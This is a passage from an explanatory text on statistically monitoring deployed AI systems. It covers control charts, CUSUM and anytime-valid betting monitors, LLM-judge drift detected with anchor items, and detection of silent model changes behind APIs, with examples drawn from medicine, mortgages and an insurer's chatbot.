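The square root is the standard deviation of the daily share, usually written σ, so people call these three-sigma limits. For p = 0.04 and n = 200, σ is 1.39 percentage points and the upper limit is about 8.2%. The lower limit is below zero, so even a day without errors would not count as unusual, although a sudden fall in recorded errors may mean that the graders have stopped reading carefully. Staff would have to grade more than 216 replies a day to get a lower limit above zero.

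The proportion chart judges each day alone and ignores the days before it. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart keeps some memory by plotting

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁,

where xᵢ is the result on day i and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limits can be tighter. Once the chart has been running for a while, they are

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)),

where μ is the baseline mean and L is often about 3. With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, the insurer's limits are 2.6% and 5.4%, which gives it a usable lower limit without any extra grading.

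The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up how far the results exceed an allowance:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k).

The chart signals when S reaches a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift people want to detect. In normal operation, most results fall below μ + k, so S keeps returning to zero. After a lasting increase, S tends to climb. A mirror-image sum, Tᵢ = max(0, Tᵢ₋₁ + μ − k − xᵢ), detects decreases.

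### How long each chart takes

Statisticians compare charts by average run length, the mean number of samples before a signal. A good chart has a long average run length when nothing has changed, because any signal then is a false alarm, and a short one after a real change.

For a chart without memory, the average run length is 1 divided by the probability of a signal on each sample. If the measurements are independent and follow a normal distribution, a result falls outside three-sigma limits 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 samples. If the mean rises by one σ, that probability increases to about 2.3% and the average run length drops to 44 samples. A CUSUM's signals depend on its earlier values, so finding its average run length takes a longer calculation. The table gives standard results for a CUSUM that watches for both increases and decreases.

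| Chart | No change | Mean shifts by 1σ | Mean shifts by 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma limits | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = σ/2, h = 4σ | 168 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, k = σ/2, h = 5σ | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

With h = 5σ, the CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than three-sigma limits and still detects the smaller shift about four times as fast. It detects a large shift slightly more slowly, so many people run both charts.

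Another way to make a Shewhart chart detect changes sooner is to add rules, such as signalling when two of three successive points lie beyond two σ on the same side. Each rule adds false alarms, and the four classic rules together reduce the average run between false alarms from 370 samples to about 92.

### The insurer's chart

The insurer counts errors, so the binomial distribution gives more accurate figures than the normal. With an upper limit of 8.2%, the proportion chart signals when 200 replies contain 17 or more errors. At a true error rate of 4%, this has a 0.30% chance of happening on any given day, or about one false alarm every 330 days.

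If a change to the model raises the rate to 6%, the probability of 17 or more errors is 9.5% a day, and the expected delay before an alarm is 10.6 days. At 2,000 replies a day, the change causes 40 extra wrong replies daily, or about 420 on average by the time of the alarm.

The baseline mean for a CUSUM of the daily counts is 8 errors. A rate of 6% would raise it to 12, so k is half the difference, 2, and each day the insurer adds the number of errors above 10 to a running sum or subtracts the shortfall. If the chart signals when the sum reaches 10, false alarms come about once in 400 days, less often than on the proportion chart. The expected delay after a rise to 6% is about 5.5 days, which prevents around 200 wrong replies. For example, four days with 12, 11, 13 and 14 errors take the sum to 2, 3, 6 and 10, so the CUSUM signals on the fourth day even though no day came near 17 errors.

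These figures assume that the insurer knows the baseline rate exactly. A 25-day baseline contains 5,000 graded replies, which gives the estimated rate a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, the proportion chart signals at 15 errors and gives a false alarm about every 66 days. If it is two standard errors too high, there are almost no false alarms, but a rise to 6% takes more than 17 days on average to detect. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in simulations of a more elaborate chart, where false alarms exceeded the intended rate when the baseline was small.

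### Choosing what to measure

Graded errors are the closest measure of what the insurer cares about, but grading is expensive. A program can count refusals and format failures (such as a reply with no figure where the customer asked for one) in all 2,000 replies at almost no cost. With a sample that large, if the share of refusals rises from its normal 4% to 6%, a proportion chart has about a 90% chance of signalling on the first day. But a model can give more wrong answers without refusing more often, so a refusal chart that does not signal is weak evidence that errors have not increased.

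An LLM judge can score more replies than people can, but if the judge changes, the control chart looks as though the model has changed.

The insurer can also send the same fixed test prompts every day. Customers cannot affect the results, so a change must come from the model, its instructions or the documents it looks up. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers when researchers repeated a set of radiology examination questions after several months. Some difference is normal for a model that samples its replies, so the baseline needs repeated runs of the same prompts. A changed answer is also not always worse. Fixed prompts cannot detect problems with questions that nobody thought to include.

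A day is a natural unit for grouping results if weekdays and weekends behave alike. Grouping by week would reduce chance variation in each point but delay the signal. Splitting a random sample by topic leaves few results for rare topics. If 2% of questions concern floods, a random sample of 200 includes about four of them. If the error rate on those questions doubled from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, which none of the charts would detect in a useful time. Grading extra flood questions and plotting them on their own chart would solve this.

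### Where the textbook assumptions fail

The binomial limits assume that graded replies are independent. If the insurer grades whole conversations, one misunderstanding can cause errors in several replies. With m replies per conversation and a correlation ρ between their errors, the variance of the daily share grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten replies and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, and the nominal three-sigma limit is at about 2.2σ. Grading only one reply from each conversation avoids this. Errors can also persist from day to day, for example while a confusing document remains in use. This persistence particularly affects a CUSUM, which adds up results from successive days.

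A related problem is excess variance. Suppose the true error rate is 3% on half of all days and 5% on the rest, with no pattern that anyone can act on. The average is still 4%, but the proportion chart now gives a false alarm about every 84 days instead of every 330. The insurer can calculate σ from the variation it observes between days. This raises the upper limit to about 9.1% and brings false alarms back to about one a year, but a real rise takes longer to detect.

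A control chart can signal a problem when users start asking harder questions, even if the model has not changed. For example, a storm may bring more questions about floods, which the model answers less accurately. The alarm is still useful because more customers are getting wrong answers, but rolling back the latest update would not help. Separate charts for each topic and a chart that adjusts for the expected difficulty of each question both help to find the cause.

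Grades may also arrive late. If a wrong reply comes to light only when an insurer rejects a claim a month later, even a CUSUM needs that month plus several days to signal a problem. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that correct answers for medical AI are often late, costly or unavailable. They recommend one test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance τ chosen by the user. A chart of incoming questions can support the first test without any grades. But if the insurer changes its flood cover, the correct answers change while customers may keep asking the same questions, in which case the chart will show no change.

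Planned updates make the old baseline out of date. The insurer can set a new baseline for each version, but it may then miss a gradual decline. If five updates each add half a percentage point, the error rate rises from 4% to 6.5%, and each new chart uses the latest rate as its baseline. Grading the old and new versions on the same questions before each switch would show the difference.

### Stable and still unacceptable

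A control chart's limits are calculated from the process's past data, not from what customers need, so a stable error rate can still be too high. Engineers separately assess a stable process's ability to meet its requirement, which they call capability.

For an error rate, the insurer compares the requirement with an upper confidence bound, as in Zhao's billing example. With 200 errors in the 5,000 replies of a 25-day baseline, the 95% bound is about 4.5%, which is low enough for a requirement of 5% but not for one of 4%. For a measured quantity such as response time, engineers often use an index. If U is the longest acceptable time, it is

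(U − μ)/3σ.

If replies take 8 seconds on average with a σ of 2 seconds, and the limit is 12 seconds, the capability index is 0.67. Manufacturers commonly ask for at least 1.33. If the times are normally distributed, about 2.3% of replies will be too slow even if the process is stable. The index means little for an unstable process, because the mean and σ will change.

Managers sometimes merge the two questions by using the required rate as the chart's control limit. If the true rate were 4% and the limit 5%, the daily rate would exceed the limit on 18% of days, and staff who investigated would find no special cause. If 4% is too high, the insurer needs a better system or a check on each reply before it goes out.

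### Charts in radiology

Most of the published tests of these methods on AI are in medicine. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities applied control charts to the images entering a model (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*). A model trained on chest X-rays will still return an answer for an X-ray of a knee, so someone should notice when the wrong images arrive.

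A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers. The team then measured the list's distance from the average for suitable images and flagged the image if that distance fell outside three-sigma limits. The method caught 98.0% of CT scans taken in the wrong plane and 98.4% of images that were not chest X-rays. It caught 85.4% of children's chest X-rays mixed in with adults', which is a harder and probably more realistic task. Simple statistics such as average brightness did not separate the images well enough.

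In a 2024 preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart of daily averages to detect changes over time. In a simulation with 100 X-rays a day, the share of unsuitable images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the chart detected the change within two days. These results show that control charts can detect unsuitable inputs, but they don't show how often a model misreads suitable ones.

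Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored more of the process. They ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on 898 past X-rays at one NHS trust and 564 at another. The monitoring platform charted the incoming images, the programs' findings and how often human readers agreed with them. Only summary results left each trust. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

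The image check flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust, and about 90% of those flagged had real problems such as poor positioning. We can learn little from the number flagged, because Luis and colleagues set the threshold near the level that 10% of the images exceed. The check would therefore have flagged nearly a tenth of them however good they were. To judge the check, we would also want to know how common the same problems were among the other 820 X-rays.

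For the programs' findings, the team used a risk-adjusted CUSUM. A statistical model estimated from each patient's age and sex the probability p that a program would report a given finding. To watch for a doubling of the odds, the standard form of the chart adds

ln(2/(1 + p)) if the program reports the finding, and −ln(1 + p) if it does not.

If p is 5%, a reported finding adds 0.64 to the chart and an absent one subtracts 0.05. If p is 50%, a reported finding adds 0.29 and an absent one subtracts 0.41. A surprising finding therefore moves the chart more than an expected one, and a run of older patients doesn't cause an alarm by itself. The same calculation would let the insurer adjust for an increase in flood questions.

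Most findings stayed stable, but four charts signalled. One program reported a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two features of the aorta less often. The other reported more masses in the middle of the chest than expected. Nobody had deliberately introduced a change, and the vendors had not updated their programs. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 80 charts would be expected to produce about four. Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and accept that some signals may be due to chance. The charts count findings without checking them against a diagnosis, so even a genuine signal could reflect a change in the patients rather than a worse program.

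Four readers at each trust also reviewed 180 X-rays apiece over ten sessions. Agreement with the AI stayed level at the first trust, but at the second the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70% to 83%. The paper's abstract suggests that this reflects growing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The data don't fully support that interpretation, since no individual reader's CUSUM chart crossed its control limits, and the paper acknowledges that the readers may have correctly learned when to trust the program.

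The platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so the results for images and findings cover only one site.

Even this much monitoring is unusual. According to Luis and colleagues, hospitals often depend on informal feedback from staff, occasional audits and reports of harm. They cite the Mayo Clinic as an exception, which uses automated alerts and daily, weekly and annual checks. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

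### The price of stricter limits

Staff who get too many false alarms will start to ignore alarms, so the obvious response is to raise the threshold. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured the drawbacks of doing so. They generated artificial patient data for 16 diseases, three times each with different random numbers, and used a CUSUM chart to track the gap in error rates between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and those with commercial insurance. Each point on the chart covered 1,200 patients. Halfway through each of the 48 runs, they widened the gap.

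| Threshold h | Changes detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Average run between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 41 of 48 | 1.5 points | 59 | 10 points |
| 6σ | 40 of 48 | 2.5 points | 27 | 21 points |
| 8σ | 38 of 48 | 2.9 points | 11 | 52 points |

Doubling the threshold cut false alarms by more than four-fifths, but the chart missed three more changes. The average detection delay also rose to about 3,400 patients, excluding changes the chart never detected.

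False alarms were far more frequent than textbook figures suggest. One reason is that the allowance k was only about a tenth of σ instead of the usual half. In theory, a one-sided CUSUM with that allowance and a threshold of 4σ should still run for about 39 points between false alarms, not 10. Roy and colleagues' breakdown of the errors suggests that the baselines were another cause. At 6σ, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of random numbers, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The set with the missed changes had an unusually noisy baseline, which raised its threshold where the change was hardest to see.

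A hospital that copies another hospital's control limits may get many false alarms or miss real changes, and it can't tell in advance which. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then setting the threshold from local data. Their data are synthetic, so no one should base settings on their exact numbers.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

All these charts assume that the model's output does not affect the outcome it predicts. In medicine, a prediction often leads to treatment, which can change that outcome.

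In an invented example, a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of vomiting after surgery if untreated. Doctors give all of them a drug that halves the risk, and 20 vomit. On a chart that compares predictions with outcomes, the model would appear to overestimate the risk. A year later, the model predicts the same 40% risk for another 100 patients, but their untreated risk is 80%. They all get the drug, and 40 vomit. The model now looks accurate on the chart, although it underestimates the untreated risk by half.

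Feng and colleagues deal with this by following only the patients who received standard care, since extra treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. These patients are not typical, because doctors treat those with high predicted risks first. If doctors come to trust the model more, they treat more high-risk patients, and the average risk among the untreated falls even if the model hasn't changed. An overall error rate for this group is therefore misleading, so the chart compares each untreated patient's outcome with that patient's predicted risk. If 40% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% vomit, the model is still accurate at that level, however few such patients remain.

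In the simplest version, the chart adds up (y − p)z for successive untreated patients, where y is 1 if the patient vomited and 0 otherwise, p is the expected probability of vomiting, and z contains the prediction and any other factors in the comparison. Since nobody knows when a change might have begun, the chart calculates this sum from every possible starting point and uses the largest sum. To set the limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed. The limit adjusts as doctors' habits alter the mix of untreated patients.

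The method needs one of two assumptions. The simpler one is that doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have vomited without treatment, among patients with the same prediction and recorded factors. This fails if a doctor also treats people because they look unwell and doesn't record that. The alternative allows for such unrecorded reasons as long as their effect stays constant. For example, if the untreated patients with a given prediction always have a risk 10 points below that of all patients with that prediction, the chart will get the level wrong but measure a change correctly. In a simulation where doctors' unrecorded reasons changed at the same moment as the model's accuracy, the chance of detecting the change fell by 30%.

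Feng and colleagues tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model on data up to May 2019 and started monitoring in mid-December, with a 20% chance of a false alarm over the period. The chart began to climb in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and raised an alarm late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. The hospital had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, which complicates the result because it may have altered which patients went untreated. The alarm gave the hospital a reason to investigate but did not show which of these changes was responsible.

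Too much trust in a model makes its failures harder to find. In a simulation where doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and the true risk changed mainly among those patients, the change took much longer to detect because almost none of them remained untreated. The insurer could have a similar problem if its chatbot wrongly tells customers that a claim will fail, because many won't submit the claim and the insurer will never find out that it would have paid.

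One remedy is to vary the treatment deliberately. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of monitoring a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high predicted risk by booking an early follow-up appointment. Some methods assign these appointments partly at random and give more weight to patients whose assignment was unlikely. For instance, a patient who had a one-in-four chance of their assignment counts four times, to make up for similar patients who were assigned differently.

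In simulations, a chart that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to signal and sometimes among the slowest. When it was fast, this was partly luck, because treatment had already made the model look worse before anything went wrong. Among the charts that adjusted for treatment, the most sensitive one checked whether predictions were too extreme for any group of patients, and it did about as well without random assignment as with it. For the others, random assignment sped up detection when risk changed among patients given an appointment, because it put more patients in that group, but slowed detection when risk changed among patients sent home without one.

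## Continuous monitoring when the judge or the model may change

An insurer that finds daily charts too slow could have an LLM judge score all 2,000 replies and rerun a statistical test after each reply. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a similar method, which tests a rolling window of recent scores, as the usual way industry monitors a judge.

Repeatedly testing a judge's scores for a drop has two faults. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, so thousands of runs will produce false alarms. The judge is also a language model, usually one that another company runs and can alter without notice, so scores may fall because the replies have become worse or because the judge has become stricter.

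### Looking too often

Suppose the insurer adds new scores to a running average at regular intervals and tests the average at the 5% level each time. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten tests, 37% after a hundred and 53% after a thousand. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

Clinical trials deal with this by fixing the number of tests in advance and making each one stricter. A chatbot has no planned end date, though, and people look at the numbers more often when they are worried. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats a deployed language model as a problem of process control and recommends anytime-valid methods for this kind of repeated use. An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often people inspect the data.

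### Betting that something has changed

The usual way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on every reply, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The gambler's wealth, which statisticians call an e-process, measures the evidence against the claim so far.

For the insurer, the claim is that 4% of replies are wrong. A gambler who suspects a rise to 6% can use the ratio of the two probabilities as the payoff. Each wrong reply multiplies the wealth by 0.06/0.04 = 1.5, and each correct reply multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.979. If the true rate is 4%, the average multiplier is

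0.04 × 1.5 + 0.96 × 0.979 = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the first five replies are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, the wealth goes from 1 to 0.98, 0.96, 1.44, 1.41 and 2.11.

The insurer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability it will accept. For α = 5%, that is 20. If nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. To see why it holds, suppose many gamblers each stop on reaching 20. Their bets are fair, so their average wealth stays at 1. Wealth is never negative, so if more than 5% of them reached 20, they alone would bring the average above 1.

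The argument doesn't mention how often anyone looks. It also lets the gambler change the size of the bet at any time, as long as each bet depends only on results already seen. In general the multiplier is

1 + λ(x − μ),

where x is the new result, μ is its expected value if nothing has changed, and λ is the size of the bet. In the example x is 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a correct one, μ is 0.04 and λ is about 0.52.

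The odds have to be fair, but the insurer only has an estimate of its normal error rate. If it sets the odds for 4% and the true rate was 4.5% all along, the average multiplier is about 1.003, so over thousands of replies the wealth grows on average even though the error rate hasn't changed. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* by accepting a bet only if its average payoff is at most 1 under every possibility that the claim allows. In one of their examples, a simulated agent's move succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure passes, since its average payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The insurer could set its odds for a normal rate of 4.5% in the same way. If staff grade 200 replies a day, it would then take about six and a half days to detect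 an error rate that was already 6% when monitoring began, compared with three and a half days at odds for 4%.

Dependence between replies can also make the odds unfair. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier responses, so successive outputs are not independent. If one wrong reply in a conversation makes the next more likely to be wrong, the bet on the next reply favours the gambler. As with control charts, grading one reply per conversation solves this.

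### A guarantee for life or an average run length

A control chart's average run length is a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality. If false alarms come once every 400 days on average, the insurer has about a 63% chance of at least one in the first 400 days and will almost certainly get one within five years. With a single running bet, the chance of ever getting a false alarm stays below 5%, however long the service runs.

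Betting delays detection because the gambler loses money while the system works normally. On a day with 8 errors in 200 graded replies, the gambler's wealth falls by more than half. After 30 such days, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. If the error rate then rises to 6%, the gambler needs about another month to reach 20.

To avoid this, a monitor can start a new bet every day. The simplest version gives each new bet a stake of 1 and adds up the wealth of all the bets so far. The total M follows the rule

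M today = (1 + M yesterday) × today's multiplier.

For example, four days with 8, 8, 12 and 13 errors have multipliers of 0.45, 0.45, 2.48 and 3.80, and the total goes to 0.45, 0.65, 4.1 and 19. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains the guarantee for this kind of monitor. If nothing changes, the expected total grows by only 1 a day, so the total takes at least 400 days on average to reach a threshold of 400. This average time is the monitor's average run length, the same measure used for a CUSUM.

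The insurer can also start a new bet every day and keep the lifetime guarantee by dividing one unit of money among all future bets. If the bet that starts on day j gets a stake of 1/(j(j + 1)), the stakes add up to 1 and Ville's inequality still applies. Later bets start with less, so they take longer to reach the threshold. The table gives approximate average delays for a rise from 4% to 6%, with 200 graded replies a day.

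| Monitor | Guarantee if nothing changes | Change on day 1 | Change after 30 days | Change after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 3.5 days | 30 days | 92 days |
| New bet every day, shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | The same | 4 days | 9 days | 12 days |
| New bet every day, full stakes, alarm at 400 | At least 400 days on average before a false alarm | 5–6 days | 5–6 days | 5–6 days |

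If an alarm means taking the chatbot offline, the lifetime guarantee may be worth an extra week's delay. If it means someone spends an hour reading replies, the insurer can accept a false alarm every year or so.

In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) ran both kinds of monitor on models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. With a threshold of 20, a single product of monthly evidence had at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, while a rule that restarted every month guaranteed only an average of at least 20 months before one. Between 2016 and 2025, the single product never reached its threshold. The restarted rule signalled in April 2018 that the scores of a model not updated since 2015 had become less closely related to who repaid early. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the single product tested only for a fall below a set tolerance.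 In simulations without any change, the restarted rule gave false alarms far less often than its guarantee allowed, in only about 2% to 4% of 116-month runs.

### Making a few human grades go further

All these delays are based on people grading 200 replies a day. An LLM judge can score the other 1,800, and the insurer can use the human grades to correct the judge. Suppose the judge marks 3% of all 2,000 replies as wrong. Among the 200 that staff also grade, the judge marks 5 as wrong and the staff mark 8. The judge's rate is too low by 3 in 200, or 1.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.5%.

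The more often the judge agrees with the staff, the more precise this estimate is. If they disagree on 2% of replies, its standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the human grades alone. To match that 1.1, staff would have to grade about 340 replies by hand. The judge doesn't have to stay the same, because if it becomes stricter tomorrow, tomorrow's human grades will correct for that too.

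Li uses the same idea to save money on LLM judges rather than on people. A cheap judge scores every item and a more expensive one scores a sample. Li keeps a separate bet for each combination of topic and quality. When the quality of only one topic fell slightly, a pooled monitor missed the fall in every run, even with the expensive judge scoring 30% of items. Separate bets caught it in almost three-quarters of runs. But both judges are language models, so nothing in this part of the system corrects the expensive judge if it changes.

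### Anchor items

To detect changes in the expensive judge, Li adds anchor items, which are old outputs that people have already graded. The current judge scores them repeatedly, mixed in with its normal work. The items and their human grades never change, so a change in the product can't affect their scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

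Another gambler bets on that gap. Suppose the judge normally scores anchors 0.05 higher than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It now scores an anchor at 0.75 that people graded at 0.50, a gap of 0.25. Li halves the gaps and adds one half, so that they always lie between 0 and 1, which turns the normal gap into 0.525 and the new one into 0.625. With a bet of λ = 0.5 that the judge has become more lenient, the multiplier is

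1 + 0.5 × (0.625 − 0.525) = 1.05.

One such score is weak evidence, but about 95 in a row would multiply the wealth by 100, the alarm threshold for one of Li's datasets. In that dataset, ten bets (five qualities, each in two directions) share a false-alarm probability of 10%. Li sets λ from past gaps, so the gambler bets very little while the gaps are normal on average.

Li tested this on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries that people had rated. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, with one of 200 anchors after every five items, and the judge changed after the 300th item. In one test, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average score for each quality rose by at most 0.072. Li then monitored the same anchor scores with three methods, including the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, with a threshold calibrated on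 60 unchanged streams. In the table, an alarm before the change does not count as a detection.

| Method | Data | False alarms on unchanged streams | Change of judge detected | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test, 5% level | Answers | 75% | 73% | 130 |
| | Summaries | 67% | 83% | 168 |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | Answers | 8% | 8% | 555 |
| | Summaries | 3% | 40% | 550 |
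| Anytime-valid bet | Answers | 3% | 97% | 498 |
| | Summaries | 3% | 83% | 555 |

On the chatbot answers, 16 of the rolling test's 60 alarms came before the change, so its apparent speed is misleading. On the same answers, the Page–Hinkley test detected the new judge no more often than it gave false alarms on unchanged streams. It did much better with larger changes and detected an artificial shift of 0.25 every time, though more slowly than the bet. Li did not try a rolling test with a limit calibrated for repeated use, which would have been a fairer comparison.

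An alarm from the anchors is most useful when the product's scores seem to be falling. If the judge becomes stricter, the main monitor will eventually signal that the product has got worse, so the anchor alarm needs to come first. Li allows some extra time, called a guard window. If the anchor alarm comes before the main monitor's alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the system attributes the change to the judge.

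Li tested this with a stricter judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro instructed to penalise every flaw and choose the lower score when in doubt. On the chatbot answers, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. On the summaries, where the stricter instructions lowered scores more, the longer window reduced these errors from 5 to none. The abstract gives this last result as 240 correct runs out of 240, but the results table lists only 120. An insurer with 2,000 replies a day would wait less than four hours for 300 more.

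Having too few anchors is a more serious problem. With 50 anchors and one re-score every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed, this time through an artificial shift. It never made this error with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge raises them.

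*Who Drifted* is a single-author preprint. Li made both real changes to the judge deliberately and replayed stored scores, and the 60 runs in each test drew on the same items. The results therefore cover two changes to one company's models and don't measure how often judges change in practice. Still, the method is quick enough for the insurer to try, since grading 200 anchors at two minutes each takes less than seven hours.

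Anchors also have weaknesses. If the insurer changes its flood cover, the human grades on old flood questions become wrong, and a judge that follows the new policy will appear to have drifted. Li pools all topics, so a change in the judge that affects only flood questions is harder to detect. When the product and the judge get worse together, the system reports only the judge's decline. The insurer then has to fix or replace the judge before it can find out that the product has worsened too.

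### Undisclosed changes in commercial models

The model that writes the replies can also change without notice. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks before anyone identified them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

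The largest of these studies covers 189 endpoints, which are addresses where a customer's program can send prompts to a particular model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried them every hour for more than four months. Each query was the single letter "x", and they asked for one token in reply. Some providers also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, meaning the logarithms of the model's probabilities for them. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request alongside other customers' requests. The team therefore compared averages:

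S = the mean, over all tokens, of |average log probability before − average log probability after|.

If three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 before and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 after, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this, a program randomly splits the responses from both periods into two groups many times and counts how often S is at least 0.2. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

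The team used a stricter rule for the live endpoints. It compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 were on models with public weights, where users might expect more stability, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

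Nobody has confirmed these changes. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details. One of the two that replied, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

### Detecting changes from the text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Other methods need only the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary in fictional reviews and news stories written by models. The method could tell different models apart, but it requires a lot of text.

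Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a cheaper method that uses prompts where two tokens almost tie for the highest score. At a very low temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), a model nearly always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens tie, it picks each about half the time. At a temperature of 0.01, raising one token's score by 0.05 makes it about 150 times as likely as the other. The same change would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token clearly scores highest.

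To find such prompts, the team sent short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. This worked for about three-quarters of the 131 endpoints they tried. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed that in one case the provider, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

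### A change is not a loss of quality

None of these methods measures whether the replies got better or worse. New graphics cards, a revised system prompt or a compressed copy of the model can shift the probabilities. In one case from the log-probability study, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider turned tokens into text. A provider could also make replies shorter without affecting the first token, and the monitor would miss that change.

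Sometimes the change is an improvement. Zhou and colleagues monitored an AI system that drafts clinical notes at a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, before and after a known update. In one version of their monitor, a language model reads past notes and edits, proposes yes-or-no questions about what might have changed, and bets on the answers for the next note. It can base its questions and bets on past notes because the monitor fixes each bet before reading the next one. The monitor estimated the normal answers from only 30 earlier examples, so its guarantee is approximate. After the update, doctors had to restructure notes or remove unnecessary text less often, and many said the notes had improved.

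This kind of alarm therefore gives the insurer a reason to rerun its fixed test questions and have staff grade the answers.

### Failures that a monitor cannot see

A monitor of outputs cannot catch a rare failure before it first happens. Suppose the chatbot reveals another customer's details once in 100,000 replies, or about every 50 days. If staff grade one reply in ten, they will take 500 days on average to see a case, and will have missed about nine others by then. A judge that reads every reply could find a case sooner. A gambler who bets that such failures happen once in 10,000 replies, against a claim of once in a million, multiplies their wealth by 100 at the first case, which can be enough for an immediate alarm.

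A monitor also can't detect an error that its labels and its judge both miss. Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor can miss a persistent mismatch that isn't reflected in the features it uses. If the model and the judge misread flood exclusions in the same way, and the staff who graded the anchors made the same mistake, the anchors won't reveal it. The insurer would have to learn of it another way, such as from the claims department when it turns down customers who were told they had cover.

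## Neural perception joined to symbolic reasoning

Monitors detect errors only after they occur, but hybrid designs, also called neurosymbolic systems, can prevent some errors by not leaving the final decision to the neural network. In one common design, the network turns an image or signal into symbols, which are named facts such as "there is a red light", and a set of rules computes the decision from them.

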